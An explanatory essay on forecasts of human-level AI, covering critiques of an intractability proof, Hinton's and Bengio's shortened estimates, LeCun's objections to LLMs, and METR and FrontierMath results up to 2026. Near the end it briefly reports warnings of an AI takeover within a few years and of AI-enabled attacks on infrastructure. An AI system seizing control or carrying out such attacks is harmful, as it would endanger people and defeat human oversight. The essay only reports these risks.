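Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found the flaw in the second step. The stream from Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including patterns that never occur in human behaviour, but Ingenia's method was only supposed to work on examples of what people do. Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that a method could learn human behaviour well and fail on these other streams, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof shows that no fast method can learn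 *every* such pattern, which computer scientists have essentially known since the 1980s.

He also shows that the proof, if it were sound, would rule out tasks computers can already do. It doesn't depend on the examples being human, so one could replace them with labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition, and "prove" that computers can't learn to classify those. In 2012, Hinton and two of his students trained a network that classified them well. One could even "prove" that computers can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

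Human behaviour is highly structured. Someone playing chess almost always makes a legal move, and someone answering a question rarely produces a random string of letters. A learning method can succeed by suiting that structure, as the networks used on ImageNet suited photographs. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle unsolvable because puzzles of that kind are hard in general. Some of them are easy, and the only way to find out is to examine the puzzle itself.

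Defenders of the theorem could reply that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour must include the hard patterns too. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. They can with pen and paper, but then their written working is part of the behaviour, and a system that sees it can learn the patterns much more easily. If the examples leave the working out, the task becomes unreasonable. For example, neither a system nor a person can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret key, so failing at this task would not show that an AI falls short of human ability.

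The theorem's supporters also have to explain why LLMs do as well as they do. Ingenia only had to beat chance by a little, and a random string of words is almost never a sensible reply. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems fail to do even this. No finite test can refute a theorem about what happens as situations grow without limit, and LLMs do get worse at longer and more complicated tasks. But van Rooij and colleagues' reading of the theorem requires performance to fall to the level of random output, which a decline alone doesn't show.

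None of this proves that learning human behaviour is tractable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it is. A repaired proof would first need a mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has. The journal that published the theorem also published his reply in 2026. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), a workshop paper from the same year, sorts objections to LLMs by the kind of limit they imply. Many of these objections are claims about learning. People who make them can accept that a computer, or even a suitably designed neural network, could produce human-level language, and still deny that training on a feasible amount of data would ever produce such a network.

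The same paper has an argument from evolution. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, either something extremely unlikely happened on Earth, or the assumption behind most intractability proofs is false. That assumption, P ≠ NP, is roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Nearly all computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it.

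A simpler reply is that producing such creatures was never intractable, but evolution's task was different from Ingenia's. Evolution had no examples of human behaviour to learn from, and it tested its results by whether animals survived. A child's position is closer to hers, since children learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples, using a brain that evolution prepared for the job. So human-like behaviour is learnable for a learner with the right starting point. No theorem has settled whether AI developers can find a good enough starting point, or make up for a worse one with more data and computing.

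## Why Hinton and Bengio shortened their estimates in 2023

No theorem establishes whether machine learning can reach human-level AI, so researchers have to judge by how well it works. In early 2023 Hinton and Bengio both concluded that it was working far better than they had expected. Both estimated that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away, but for different reasons, and Bengio was much more confident in that range than Hinton.

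### What they said and when

For decades Hinton saw his work on neural networks as part of a project that might succeed in a century, as Rothman reported in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built* (2023). By 2015 he had told Bostrom, at a conference at the Royal Society in London, that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070", according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

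In March 2023, Hinton told CBS News that until quite recently he had expected "general purpose AI" in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take "20 years or less" (quoted in University of Toronto, *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI*, 2023). When the interviewer asked whether five years was a silly suggestion, Hinton said he wouldn't completely rule it out, though he would have a few years earlier.

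On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google. He told the paper he used to think that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" (quoted in The Decoder, 2023), but he gave no new estimate. Someone on Twitter asked him for one the next day, and on 3 May he replied, "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence." He added that he might be totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking people.

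In August, Bengio wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that human-level AI had once seemed "decades to centuries away" and that he now expected it in 5 to 20 years "with 90% confidence".

| Date in 2023 | Who and where | What the estimate is for | Earlier estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Hinton, CBS News | General-purpose AI | 20 to 50 years | 20 years or less |
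| 1 May | Hinton, New York Times | AI smarter than people | 30 to 50 years or longer | None given |
| 3 May | Hinton, Twitter | AI smarter than people | None given | 5 to 20 years, without much confidence |
| August | Bengio, his website | Human-level AI | Decades to centuries | 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence |

Both men clearly shortened their estimates, but their old estimates are vaguer than their new ones. Hinton's two accounts of his old estimate differ by ten years at the near end, perhaps because "smarter than people" is a higher bar than "general purpose". Neither quite matches what he said in 2015, when he named 2070 as the earliest date. That was still 47 years away in 2023, so he must have either shortened his estimate at least once before ChatGPT or remembered himself as more optimistic than he was. Bengio's memory varied too, since he had told the senators in July that he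 used to expect a few decades to a century.

Hinton's remarks that spring were also not always consistent. He told MIT Technology Review that machines were already "very close" to being more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023), but the range of dates he posted that same week extended to 2043.

### Mortal computation

Hinton had long believed that brains learn better than digital networks do, and that networks would improve as researchers made them more like brains. He told Toronto Life, in *Rage Against the Machine*, that he had believed in the brain's superiority "last year, and the year before that, and the 48 years before that". He said he changed his mind because of work that began as an attempt to make AI use less energy.

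Digital computers use so much power partly because they keep software separate from hardware. Every transistor has to be clearly on or off, which takes precise manufacturing and plenty of electricity. In return, any two machines can run the same program and get exactly the same result. Hinton asked what engineers could save by giving up that ability. In an analog chip, a network's weight could be the conductance of a tiny component, meaning how easily current flows through it. The current through the component equals the voltage times the conductance, so the component multiplies using very little energy. Currents that meet in one wire add up, which gives the sum that an artificial neuron needs.

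But no two such chips are identical. In a made-up example, a component set to 2.0 behaves like 2.1 on one chip and 1.8 on another. Training on the first chip adjusts the other weights to make up for the extra 0.1. If those settings are copied to the second chip, the network corrects for a fault that chip doesn't have. The learned settings work only on the first chip, so what it learned is lost when it breaks.

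Hinton called this "mortal computation" in December 2022. A month later, *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) used the term for systems in which software and hardware are no longer clearly separate.

Mortal computers need their own way of learning. Backpropagation can only calculate how much each weight contributed to an error if it has an accurate description of what every component did, and an analog chip doesn't provide one. Hinton devised an alternative called the forward-forward algorithm, which doesn't need to send anything backwards through the network. The network processes real data in one pass and fake data in another, and each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the fake data.

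The result disappointed Hinton. According to Toronto Life, the more his system resembled a brain, the less power it used and the worse it performed. It was also slow to pass on what it had learned, because a mortal computer can teach another only by having that computer imitate its outputs.

In a public lecture in Cambridge on 25 May 2023, "Two Paths to Intelligence", Hinton concluded that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge. His abstract, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), gives two advantages of digital systems. Exact copies of a model can share what they learn, and backpropagation "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware".

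The second advantage is weak evidence about brains. Nobody knows what algorithm the brain uses, and the forward-forward algorithm was one researcher's attempt at a procedure the brain might plausibly use. Its failure would count against brains only if it closely resembled what they do, and its poor performance is a reason to doubt that it does. The words "yet found" leave open the possibility that evolution may have found a procedure that people haven't. So Hinton's case that digital learning had overtaken the brain had to rest mostly on what digital networks could do.

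### What the chatbots did

TIME places Hinton's "slow eureka moment" in February 2023, and the CBS interview took place on 1 March, according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2023). OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 until 14 March, so its release can't explain his first revision, although he often cited the model afterwards. The earlier evidence came from ChatGPT and the LLMs he could study at Google.

Some of the evidence was informal. Rothman describes how Hinton asked ChatGPT to explain a joke he had written, "Fox News is an oxy moron." The program first answered that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. When Hinton pointed out the space in "oxy moron", it did something he hadn't thought a program could do and found the second pun, which compares the channel to OxyContin, an addictive painkiller.

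In May Hinton described a puzzle he had given GPT-4. Some rooms in a house are white, some blue and some yellow. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 recommended painting the blue rooms yellow. White paint would have been the more natural choice, as Hinton partly acknowledged, but the answer works, and finding it requires some understanding of what fading means and how long it takes. He put the model's reasoning at an IQ of about 80 or 90 and said people were still better at reasoning.

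One joke and one puzzle can't show how often a program would succeed with others like them. Hinton also had a general argument for taking such answers seriously. When critics called LLMs glorified autocomplete, he replied that a system has to understand the text to be really good at predicting the next word. That is plausible for very good prediction, but it doesn't show that the predictors of 2023 were good enough to require understanding. Training rewards whatever lowers the error, and a network may predict quite well using shallow patterns, without anything that deserves to be called understanding.

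Hinton was also extrapolating from recent progress. He told the New York Times to compare AI in 2023 with AI five years earlier, take the difference and "propagate it forwards". This argument doesn't depend on any theory of learning, but it assumes that the next five years will bring as much progress as the previous five.

### A trillion connections against a hundred trillion

Hinton most often compared LLMs and the brain by their number of connections and how much they knew. He said the largest LLMs had about a trillion connections and the brain has about 100 trillion, yet the LLMs knew far more. At a conference on 3 May, he said they knew a thousand times as much as one person, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. If these figures were right, an LLM would hold 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection as a person does. He made the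 same comparison to Scott Pelley of *60 Minutes*, in an exchange that Digital Scholarship reproduced, and took it as a sign that LLMs have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

The count itself is unreliable. Developers report a model's number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a parameter isn't quite a connection. An LLM applies the same weights to every word of a passage, so one parameter does the work of many connections. A brain can't reuse a synapse elsewhere in this way. But a synapse has several properties that can change, so it may store more than one number. OpenAI never published GPT-4's size. If an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters is right, the brain has 56 times as many connections as GPT-4 has parameters, instead of 100 times as many. These uncertainties are too small to close a gap of 100,000.

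"A thousand times as much" is a bigger problem, since nobody measured it. It seems to refer to written knowledge. GPT-4 could answer questions about Portuguese tax, medieval history and the chemistry of glue, a wider range than any one person could manage. But much of a brain's wiring is for seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, and people also know things that quizzes don't test, such as how to carry a full cup upstairs or which of their friends is upset. Counting all of a person's connections but only their book knowledge makes the brain look inefficient.

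The comparison also leaves out how much language each learner was exposed to. OpenAI assembled about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to train GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, according to a forum thread called *"How Your Brain Organizes Information" video*. At about three quarters of a word per token, that is some 375 billion words, nearly 4,000 times the 100 million that a child has heard, at most, by the age of 13. If GPT-4 was trained on at least as many words as GPT-3 and has a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, it learned less from each word than people do.

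That calculation is crude, because children also learn by looking and doing, and GPT-3 didn't read all of the collection. Still, it suggests why the two kinds of efficiency come apart:

GPT-3: 500 billion tokens ÷ 175 billion weights ≈ 3 tokens per weight

child: 100 trillion connections ÷ 100 million words = 1 million connections per word

A network trained on more text than it can store has to find patterns that cover many sentences at once, which packs a lot of knowledge into each weight. A child has connections to spare and very little text, so learning quickly matters more than saving space. A child would probably store little knowledge per connection even with an excellent learning algorithm. Hinton's comparison therefore supports the claim that backpropagation stores knowledge compactly, but it doesn't show that backpropagation learns better from the same experience.

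It does weaken one argument for a long timeline, that a network must be about as large as a brain before it can know as much as a person. Hinton told TIME that the existing digital intelligence might already be better than the brain and was "just not scaled up quite as big". TIME estimated that at the current rate of growth, AI systems might have 100 trillion connections in less than five years. But a network that size would need about 290 trillion tokens to keep GPT-3's ratio of text to weights, some 570 times as many as OpenAI had collected. Developers would have to find that much text or train the network with less text per weight.

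### What digital systems can do that brains can't

Hinton and Bengio both start from the fact that a digital model is a list of numbers, which developers can copy exactly onto thousands of machines. They can give each machine different data and combine what the machines learn. Exact copying is the part of Hinton's argument that depends least on guesses about the brain. It is also the core of Bengio's Hypothesis 2, that a computer that learns as well as a person would generally surpass people.

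The copies combine what they learn by averaging their weight changes. Suppose three copies of a network each read a different page, and backpropagation gives changes of +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04 for one weight. Every copy then raises that weight by the average, 0.02. After the copies update all their other weights the same way, they are identical again, and each has learned something from all three pages. Hinton told the BBC, in an interview that Fortune (2023) also covered, that it was as if 10,000 people automatically knew whatever one of them learned. Bengio pointed out that developers already trained large networks this way, so this part of Hypothesis 2 was established practice in 2023.

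Hinton illustrated the benefit by comparing a doctor who has seen a thousand patients with one who has seen a hundred million. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, the first doctor will probably never see a case, while the second will have seen about a thousand, enough to notice which treatments help.

His account needs two corrections. First, the copies of ChatGPT that talked to the public in 2023 had fixed weights, so they did not share what they picked up in conversation. The pooling took place during training. Second, pooling has diminishing returns. Each copy computes a noisy estimate of the best change to the weights, and averaging *n* independent estimates reduces the noise by a factor of √*n*. With 10,000 copies, the network processes 10,000 times as much text per step, but the noise is only 100 times smaller.

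People can't average their brains. Even if somebody could read out every synapse in a physicist's head, the numbers would be useless to a student whose neurons connect differently. The physicist has to talk, and Bengio notes that speech conveys only about 39 bits per second. Take a model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each:

size of the model = 10¹² × 16 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

sent at the speed of speech = 1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 39 ≈ 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 13,000 years

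sent over a 100-gigabit link = 1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10¹¹ = 160 seconds

Someone who talked for eight hours a day for 50 years would produce about 20 billion bits, or 2.6 gigabytes. The link could carry that in a fifth of a second.

These figures exaggerate the practical difference, because speech doesn't have to transmit a whole brain. "The bridge is closed" takes a second or two to say and can save an hour's drive, since the listener already knows what bridges are and where this one goes. Computers also need time to exchange weights. If the copies of a trillion-weight model needed 100,000 exchanges of 160 seconds each, the exchanges alone would take half a year, so engineers need faster links or less frequent exchanges. Computers still have an enormous advantage, especially with skills that nobody can put into words, such as playing the piano, because a developer can copy a network that has learned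 them.

### Energy and small samples

Brains also have advantages, and Bengio listed some of them, including low power use. He estimated that a brain uses about 12 watts, while the 10,000 GPUs that a developer might use to train an LLM use about a million watts, more than 80,000 times as much. The gap is smaller for the total energy used in learning. At those rates, a brain uses 3.2 megawatt-hours over 30 years, and the GPUs use 2,400 megawatt-hours over 100 days of training, roughly 760 times as much.

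High energy use makes an AI system more expensive, but it doesn't stop anyone with enough money from building one. The energy used in training is also spread across many copies, because developers train a model once and can then run any number of copies, whereas every child has to learn from scratch. Bengio saw a possible advantage for machines, since evolution had to keep the brain's energy use low, which may have ruled out designs that engineers are free to try.

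The brain's ability to learn from few examples is a more serious advantage. A child who has seen one picture of a giraffe can recognise the next giraffe. Bengio attributes such abilities partly to inductive biases, which are built-in assumptions, produced by evolution, that make some things easier to learn than others. He thought the LLMs of 2023 lacked these biases but that researchers might imitate some of them.

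A defender of Hinton's view could reply that evolution and several years of looking at animals had prepared the child. A trained LLM can also pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its instructions, so it may be fairer to compare it with an educated adult than with a baby. This ability helps when the new task resembles something in the training data, but much less in an unfamiliar laboratory or workshop, where examples are scarce and each one may take a day's work to produce. Bandwidth can't make up for data that nobody has collected, so if human-level AI has to manage in such places too, the brain's ability to learn from few examples is a reason for a longer timeline.

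Hinton treated the digital advantages as a reason to think that machines might soon overtake people, while Bengio used them mainly to explain what would follow once machines matched people. He credited Hinton's Cambridge talk with explaining well that a machine using only the principles of human intelligence would automatically become superhuman, because of its exact calculations and fast communication. This could be true whether human-level AI arrived in 2030 or 2130. Computers had been able to copy files for decades before 2023, so the digital advantages became a reason to change an estimate only when the networks had learned something worth copying.

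### Bengio's three reasons

Bengio had worried a little about superhuman AI before. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and understood its argument that people could lose control of such systems, but he still thought the danger was distant. For almost a decade, his research had aimed to give neural networks what he calls system 2 abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning, which he considered the main thing they still lacked.

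When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its mistakes. He found incoherent answers and took them as a sign that system 2 was still a long way off. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it usually did. It seemed to him that the best systems had largely mastered language and were essentially passing the Turing test, "at some statistical threshold", which neither he nor many of his colleagues had expected. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he again said that ChatGPT had made him realise AI was moving much faster than they had anticipated.

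The second reason was GPT-4, which reasoned noticeably better than ChatGPT. Bengio thought OpenAI had probably changed nothing fundamental in the design. More computing power and longer training, or better data, seemed to have been enough. This challenged the argument in his own papers that system 2 abilities needed ingredients that LLMs lacked. If scale alone was supplying some of those ingredients, the gap might be smaller than he had thought.

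Bengio's third reason was research in his own laboratory, where he had been working for more than two years on a new way to train large networks that might close the system 2 gap. He wrote that he had begun to realize he had to change his estimates radically.

The second and third reasons partly conflict, because Bengio's new method is necessary only if the progress that scale brought to GPT-4 will stall before the human level. Together they still shorten the timeline, since either scale or a new method would be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that scale had a 50% chance of reaching human-level AI within 20 years and new methods had an independent 30% chance. The chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − (0.5 × 0.7), or 65%. Hinton seems to have relied more on scale. The Decoder reports that he thought deep learning could reproduce the full range of human intelligence if developers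 scaled it up enough, while LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus believed that AI needed fundamentally different designs.

Some of Bengio's reasons were easier for other people to check than others. Anyone online could test ChatGPT's command of language, and millions did. They couldn't check whether it passed the Turing test at a "statistical threshold", because he named neither a threshold nor an experiment. They could also give GPT-4 and ChatGPT the same problems and confirm that GPT-4 reasoned better. But only OpenAI knew how it had built GPT-4, so Bengio's belief that the design hadn't fundamentally changed was an informed guess, as he acknowledged with the word "likely". The guess matters because a company could buy further gains if they came from scale, but might have to wait for them if they depended on new discoveries.

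Almost nobody outside Bengio's group could assess the third reason. He described the method only as potentially able to close the gap, and in August he reported no results from it. An expert's opinion is valuable partly because of his private knowledge, but researchers tend to be hopeful about their own unfinished projects. A reader in 2023 could not tell how much of Bengio's view of the method was hope.

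Bengio's confidence is harder to justify than the direction of his change. Counting from August 2023, he gave a 90% chance to arrival between 2028 and 2043, which left 10% for earlier arrival, later arrival and no arrival at all. He had previously thought arrival would likely take decades to centuries, and he now gave at most 10% to nearly all of that span.

Probability theory shows how strong his evidence would have to be for this. In odds form, Bayes's rule says:

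new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false

Suppose that before ChatGPT, Bengio had given human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, or odds of 1 to 9. To reach 90%, or 9 to 1, he would need evidence that is 81 times more likely if human-level AI is less than 20 years away than if it isn't. Fluent chatbots are surely more likely if it is that close. But they would also exist if language turned out to be easy and the rest took another 40 years, and it isn't obvious that they would be 81 times less likely in that case. Hinton gave the same range "without much confidence", which fits this evidence better. Bengio himself had been less definite in June, when he summarised expert opinion as saying that superhuman abilities could come in just a few years or could take decades.

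### An old premise and new evidence

Before 2023, Hinton and Bengio both expected human-level AI to take decades at least, even though Hinton had spent half a century trying to build networks that work like brains. The premise that brains are machines therefore doesn't explain why they shortened their estimates when they did.

Firmer belief that the brain is a machine could not have moved Hinton's and Bengio's dates by much either. They had bet their careers on human-level AI, so they presumably already put the chance that it is possible close to 100%. Raising that chance from 95% to 100% would raise the chance of arrival by 2043 by only about a twentieth, for example from 19% to 20%. Their dates moved as much as they did because evidence about LLMs changed their minds about how soon human-level AI would come if it is possible.

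Hinton's favourite comparison, between weights and synapses, does depend on the brain being a certain kind of machine, one that learns by changing connections. But he had accepted that since he was a student. In 2023 he changed his mind about whether brains or digital neural networks learn better. He had based his research on the expectation that AI would improve by becoming more like the brain, but he now thought it was improving because of backpropagation and exact copying, which brains probably don't use. Someone could fully accept Bengio's first hypothesis and still reject Hinton's new conclusion. If ChatGPT had been a disappointment, Hinton and Bengio could have kept both the hypothesis and their old estimates.

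## How estimates and AI capabilities have moved since 2023

Since 2023 Hinton and Bengio have given several new estimates, some of when AI might match or surpass people and others of when a serious accident might happen or how much time is left to regulate. LeCun has continued to argue that the whole industry is building the wrong kind of system. By late 2026 there were enough test results to check some of what the three had expected.

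### Hinton's dates

In his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in February 2024, Hinton gave even odds that AI would be smarter than people within 20 years. In April 2025, he told CBS News that such AI was 4 to 19 years away. That August, CNN reported that he called 5 to 20 years a reasonable bet for AGI.

These estimates barely changed in wording, but they got later in calendar years. The range he posted in May 2023 ran from 2028 to 2043, while "5 to 20 years" in August 2025 means 2030 to 2045. He probably had a round range in mind and repeated it, since two years of rapid progress are unlikely to have persuaded him to expect AI two years later. Only "4 to 19" looks like an attempt to allow for the passing of time, and it subtracts one year when nearly two had passed.

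His estimates got shorter in 2026. Press reports gave his range as 5 to 10 years in September and 3 to 10 years in November, the second from an interview on the American television programme *Firing Line*. In 观察者网's Chinese translation of that interview, *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), he attributes the change to people inside the big technology companies, who told him they feared superintelligence could come in the next few years. He used to think it was 10 or 20 years off.

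Another push toward shorter timelines came from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026 and gave that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Hinton said he had been scaring people by telling them AI might get smarter than them within 10 years. Then he heard Christiano say "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months", which he called terrifying (Freedom Bunker, *That's Terrifying*, 2026). On stage, Christiano spoke instead about an AI takeover. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes him as seeing a high risk of one within three years and "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months".

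Eighteen months from November 2026 is May 2028, the month Hinton's 2023 range began. So Christiano's date was within what Hinton had already thought possible, but now a researcher he respected took the early end of that range seriously.

Hinton relayed the 18-month figure without adopting it as his own estimate, but some reports missed this distinction. Digi24's *„Nașul AI” îi va avertiza pe liderii UE*, a Romanian article based on one in The Telegraph, opens with the claim that a superintelligent AI will take over within three years and kill people unless someone stops it. Neither man said that in the remarks the article quotes.

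Hinton had promised to take Christiano's warning to the leaders of the European Union in Dublin. They met on 13 November, as Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, and Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) reported that day. Linda Ikeji's Blog wrongly gives the date as 20 November. Afterwards the Irish premier, Micheál Martin, spoke of Hinton's call for global regulation, and the Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of the "enormous risks" of runaway AI. Neither mentioned a date in the remarks reported in LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than 'ruination' of mankind*.

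Two other deadlines Hinton gave that autumn could be mistaken for predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. In a podcast interview on 6 October, he said there might be only one or two years left to prepare regulation and safety measures, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). A month later he told the Guardian that an accident on the scale of Chernobyl could happen that year or the next, according to Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026). He meant something like an AI-based attack that causes severe power cuts or paralyses the financial system for a week. Such an attack would require an AI that is very good at hacking, which is a much lower bar than human-level AI.

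### Bengio's dates

In his US Senate statement of July 2023, Bengio placed all three Turing laureates' estimates for human-level AI in roughly the same range, from a few years to a couple of decades. In an October 2025 interview with the Wall Street Journal, he gave 5 to 10 years, but for major risks from AI. The two estimates can't be compared directly, because a forecaster could reasonably expect major risks well before human-level AI. For example, an AI could help somebody make a biological weapon while still being worse than people at many other tasks.

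In September 2026, Bengio and Hinton joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in a paper on automated AI research. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported their warning that such research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster, and their call for governments to act. The warning fits Bengio's view that a single "AGI moment" has lost its meaning. If AI becomes superhuman at AI research first, the date when it matches people at most other things may not be the one to worry about.

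| Date | Who and where | Estimate | What it is for | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Bengio, US Senate, also for Hinton and LeCun | A few years to a couple of decades | Human-level AI | Until the early 2040s |
| February 2024 | Hinton, Romanes Lecture | Even odds within 20 years | AI smarter than people | By 2044 |
| April 2025 | Hinton, CBS News | 4 to 19 years | AI smarter than people | 2029 to 2044 |
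| August 2025 | Hinton, CNN | 5 to 20 years | AGI | 2030 to 2045 |
| October 2025 | Bengio, Wall Street Journal | 5 to 10 years | Major risks | 2030 to 2035 |
| October 2026 | Hinton, podcast | Perhaps 1 or 2 years | Time left to prepare regulation | 2027 to 2028 |
| November 2026 | Hinton, Guardian | This year or next | A Chernobyl-scale accident | 2026 to 2027 |
| November 2026 | Hinton, Toronto | Within 10 years | AI smarter than people | By 2036 |
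| November 2026 | Hinton, *Firing Line* | The next few years, according to company insiders | Superintelligence | Not exact |

For comparison, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have.

### LeCun's objection to LLMs

LeCun expects machines to eventually outperform people in every field, but he doesn't think LLMs will do it. In September 2026 he still called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

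One of his reasons is that errors accumulate. An LLM writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of sending the answer off course, and the model can never get back. Then:

chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer is right 0.005% of the time. By this reasoning, an LLM should almost always fail at long tasks, even if it is good at short ones.

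The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that a model can't recover from a mistake was wrong. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of many LLMs trained to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. These models often correct earlier mistakes as they work, so one error doesn't necessarily make the final answer wrong.

His argument about data has held up better. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry some 2 megabytes per second:

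child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

LLM: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A person reading eight hours a day would need about half a million years to read the LLM's training text, yet the child has taken in slightly more data through the eyes alone. LeCun concludes that text contains too little information for a system to learn how the world works. That would explain why AI systems could pass law exams long before any robot could clear a dinner table.

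Critics answer that most visual data is repetitive, since one moment looks much like the next. LeCun thinks this helps, because a system can only learn to predict data that has some regularity. Children born blind are a harder case for him, because they grow up as intelligent as others without any visual data. They do touch things, move about and notice what happens, so perhaps acting on the world matters more than the quantity of data, which would still count against learning from text alone.

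LeCun also set out an alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Its core is a "world model", a network that predicts how a situation will change if the system takes a certain action. To plan, the system tries out different actions in the model, scores the predicted results and carries out the action with the best score. A person does something similar when working out how to get a sofa through a door before lifting it.

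Predicting every detail of a scene would be impossible and mostly useless. Nobody can say how each leaf on a tree will move in the next second. LeCun therefore wants the network to predict only an abstract summary of what comes next. He calls the design a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. During training, the network sees part of a video, *x*, and has to predict a hidden part, *y*. An encoder *E* turns each part into a list of numbers, and a predictor *P* guesses the second list from the first:

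error = ‖*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *E*(*y*)‖²

The encoder can leave out the leaves because the formula doesn't require it to represent them. But it could also produce the same list for every video, which would reduce the error to zero without the encoder learning anything. Much of the research on JEPA is about preventing this collapse, for instance by computing *E*(*y*) with a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

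At Meta, LeCun's group tested the idea in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). They trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, then on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. They gave it a picture of the goal, and it chose the movements whose predicted outcome looked most like that picture. In laboratories it had never seen, the arm picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. That is a success for so little robot data, but it is very far from human-level AI, much further than LLMs were by then at language tasks.

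LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to pursue this approach at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. In late 2024 he thought human-level AI was possible within 5 to 10 years if his research programme worked, though he expected it to take longer. Taken at face value, that means 2029 to 2034 at the earliest, which is inside the ranges Hinton and Bengio had given. The three disagree much more about which systems will reach human-level AI, and that affects how far progress in LLMs should change anyone's timeline. Hinton sees a better LLM as a step towards human-level AI, while LeCun mostly does not.

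### Longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which ones the model gets right. It then fits a curve that, in simplified form, looks like this:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half, so *h* is its "50% time horizon".

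| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled almost eight times in 35 months, or about once every four and a half months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a faster pace since 2024, with a doubling every 89 days. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, lowering recent models' values by up to 20%, which is only a third of one doubling.

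The limits of the task set matter more. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable because the set has too few tasks that long, so METR can't say how far the best models have progressed since. A 50% horizon is also a generous standard. With *k* set to 1 for illustration, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 3 hours, and 95% only on tasks of up to 38 minutes. The tasks also don't require the model to deal with colleagues, office politics or a client who repeatedly changes the brief.

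### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, with answers a program can check. When the hardest part, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved before, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning that strong models' scores no longer differed enough to distinguish them.

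The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the revised Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. Even so, the corrections cannot plausibly explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

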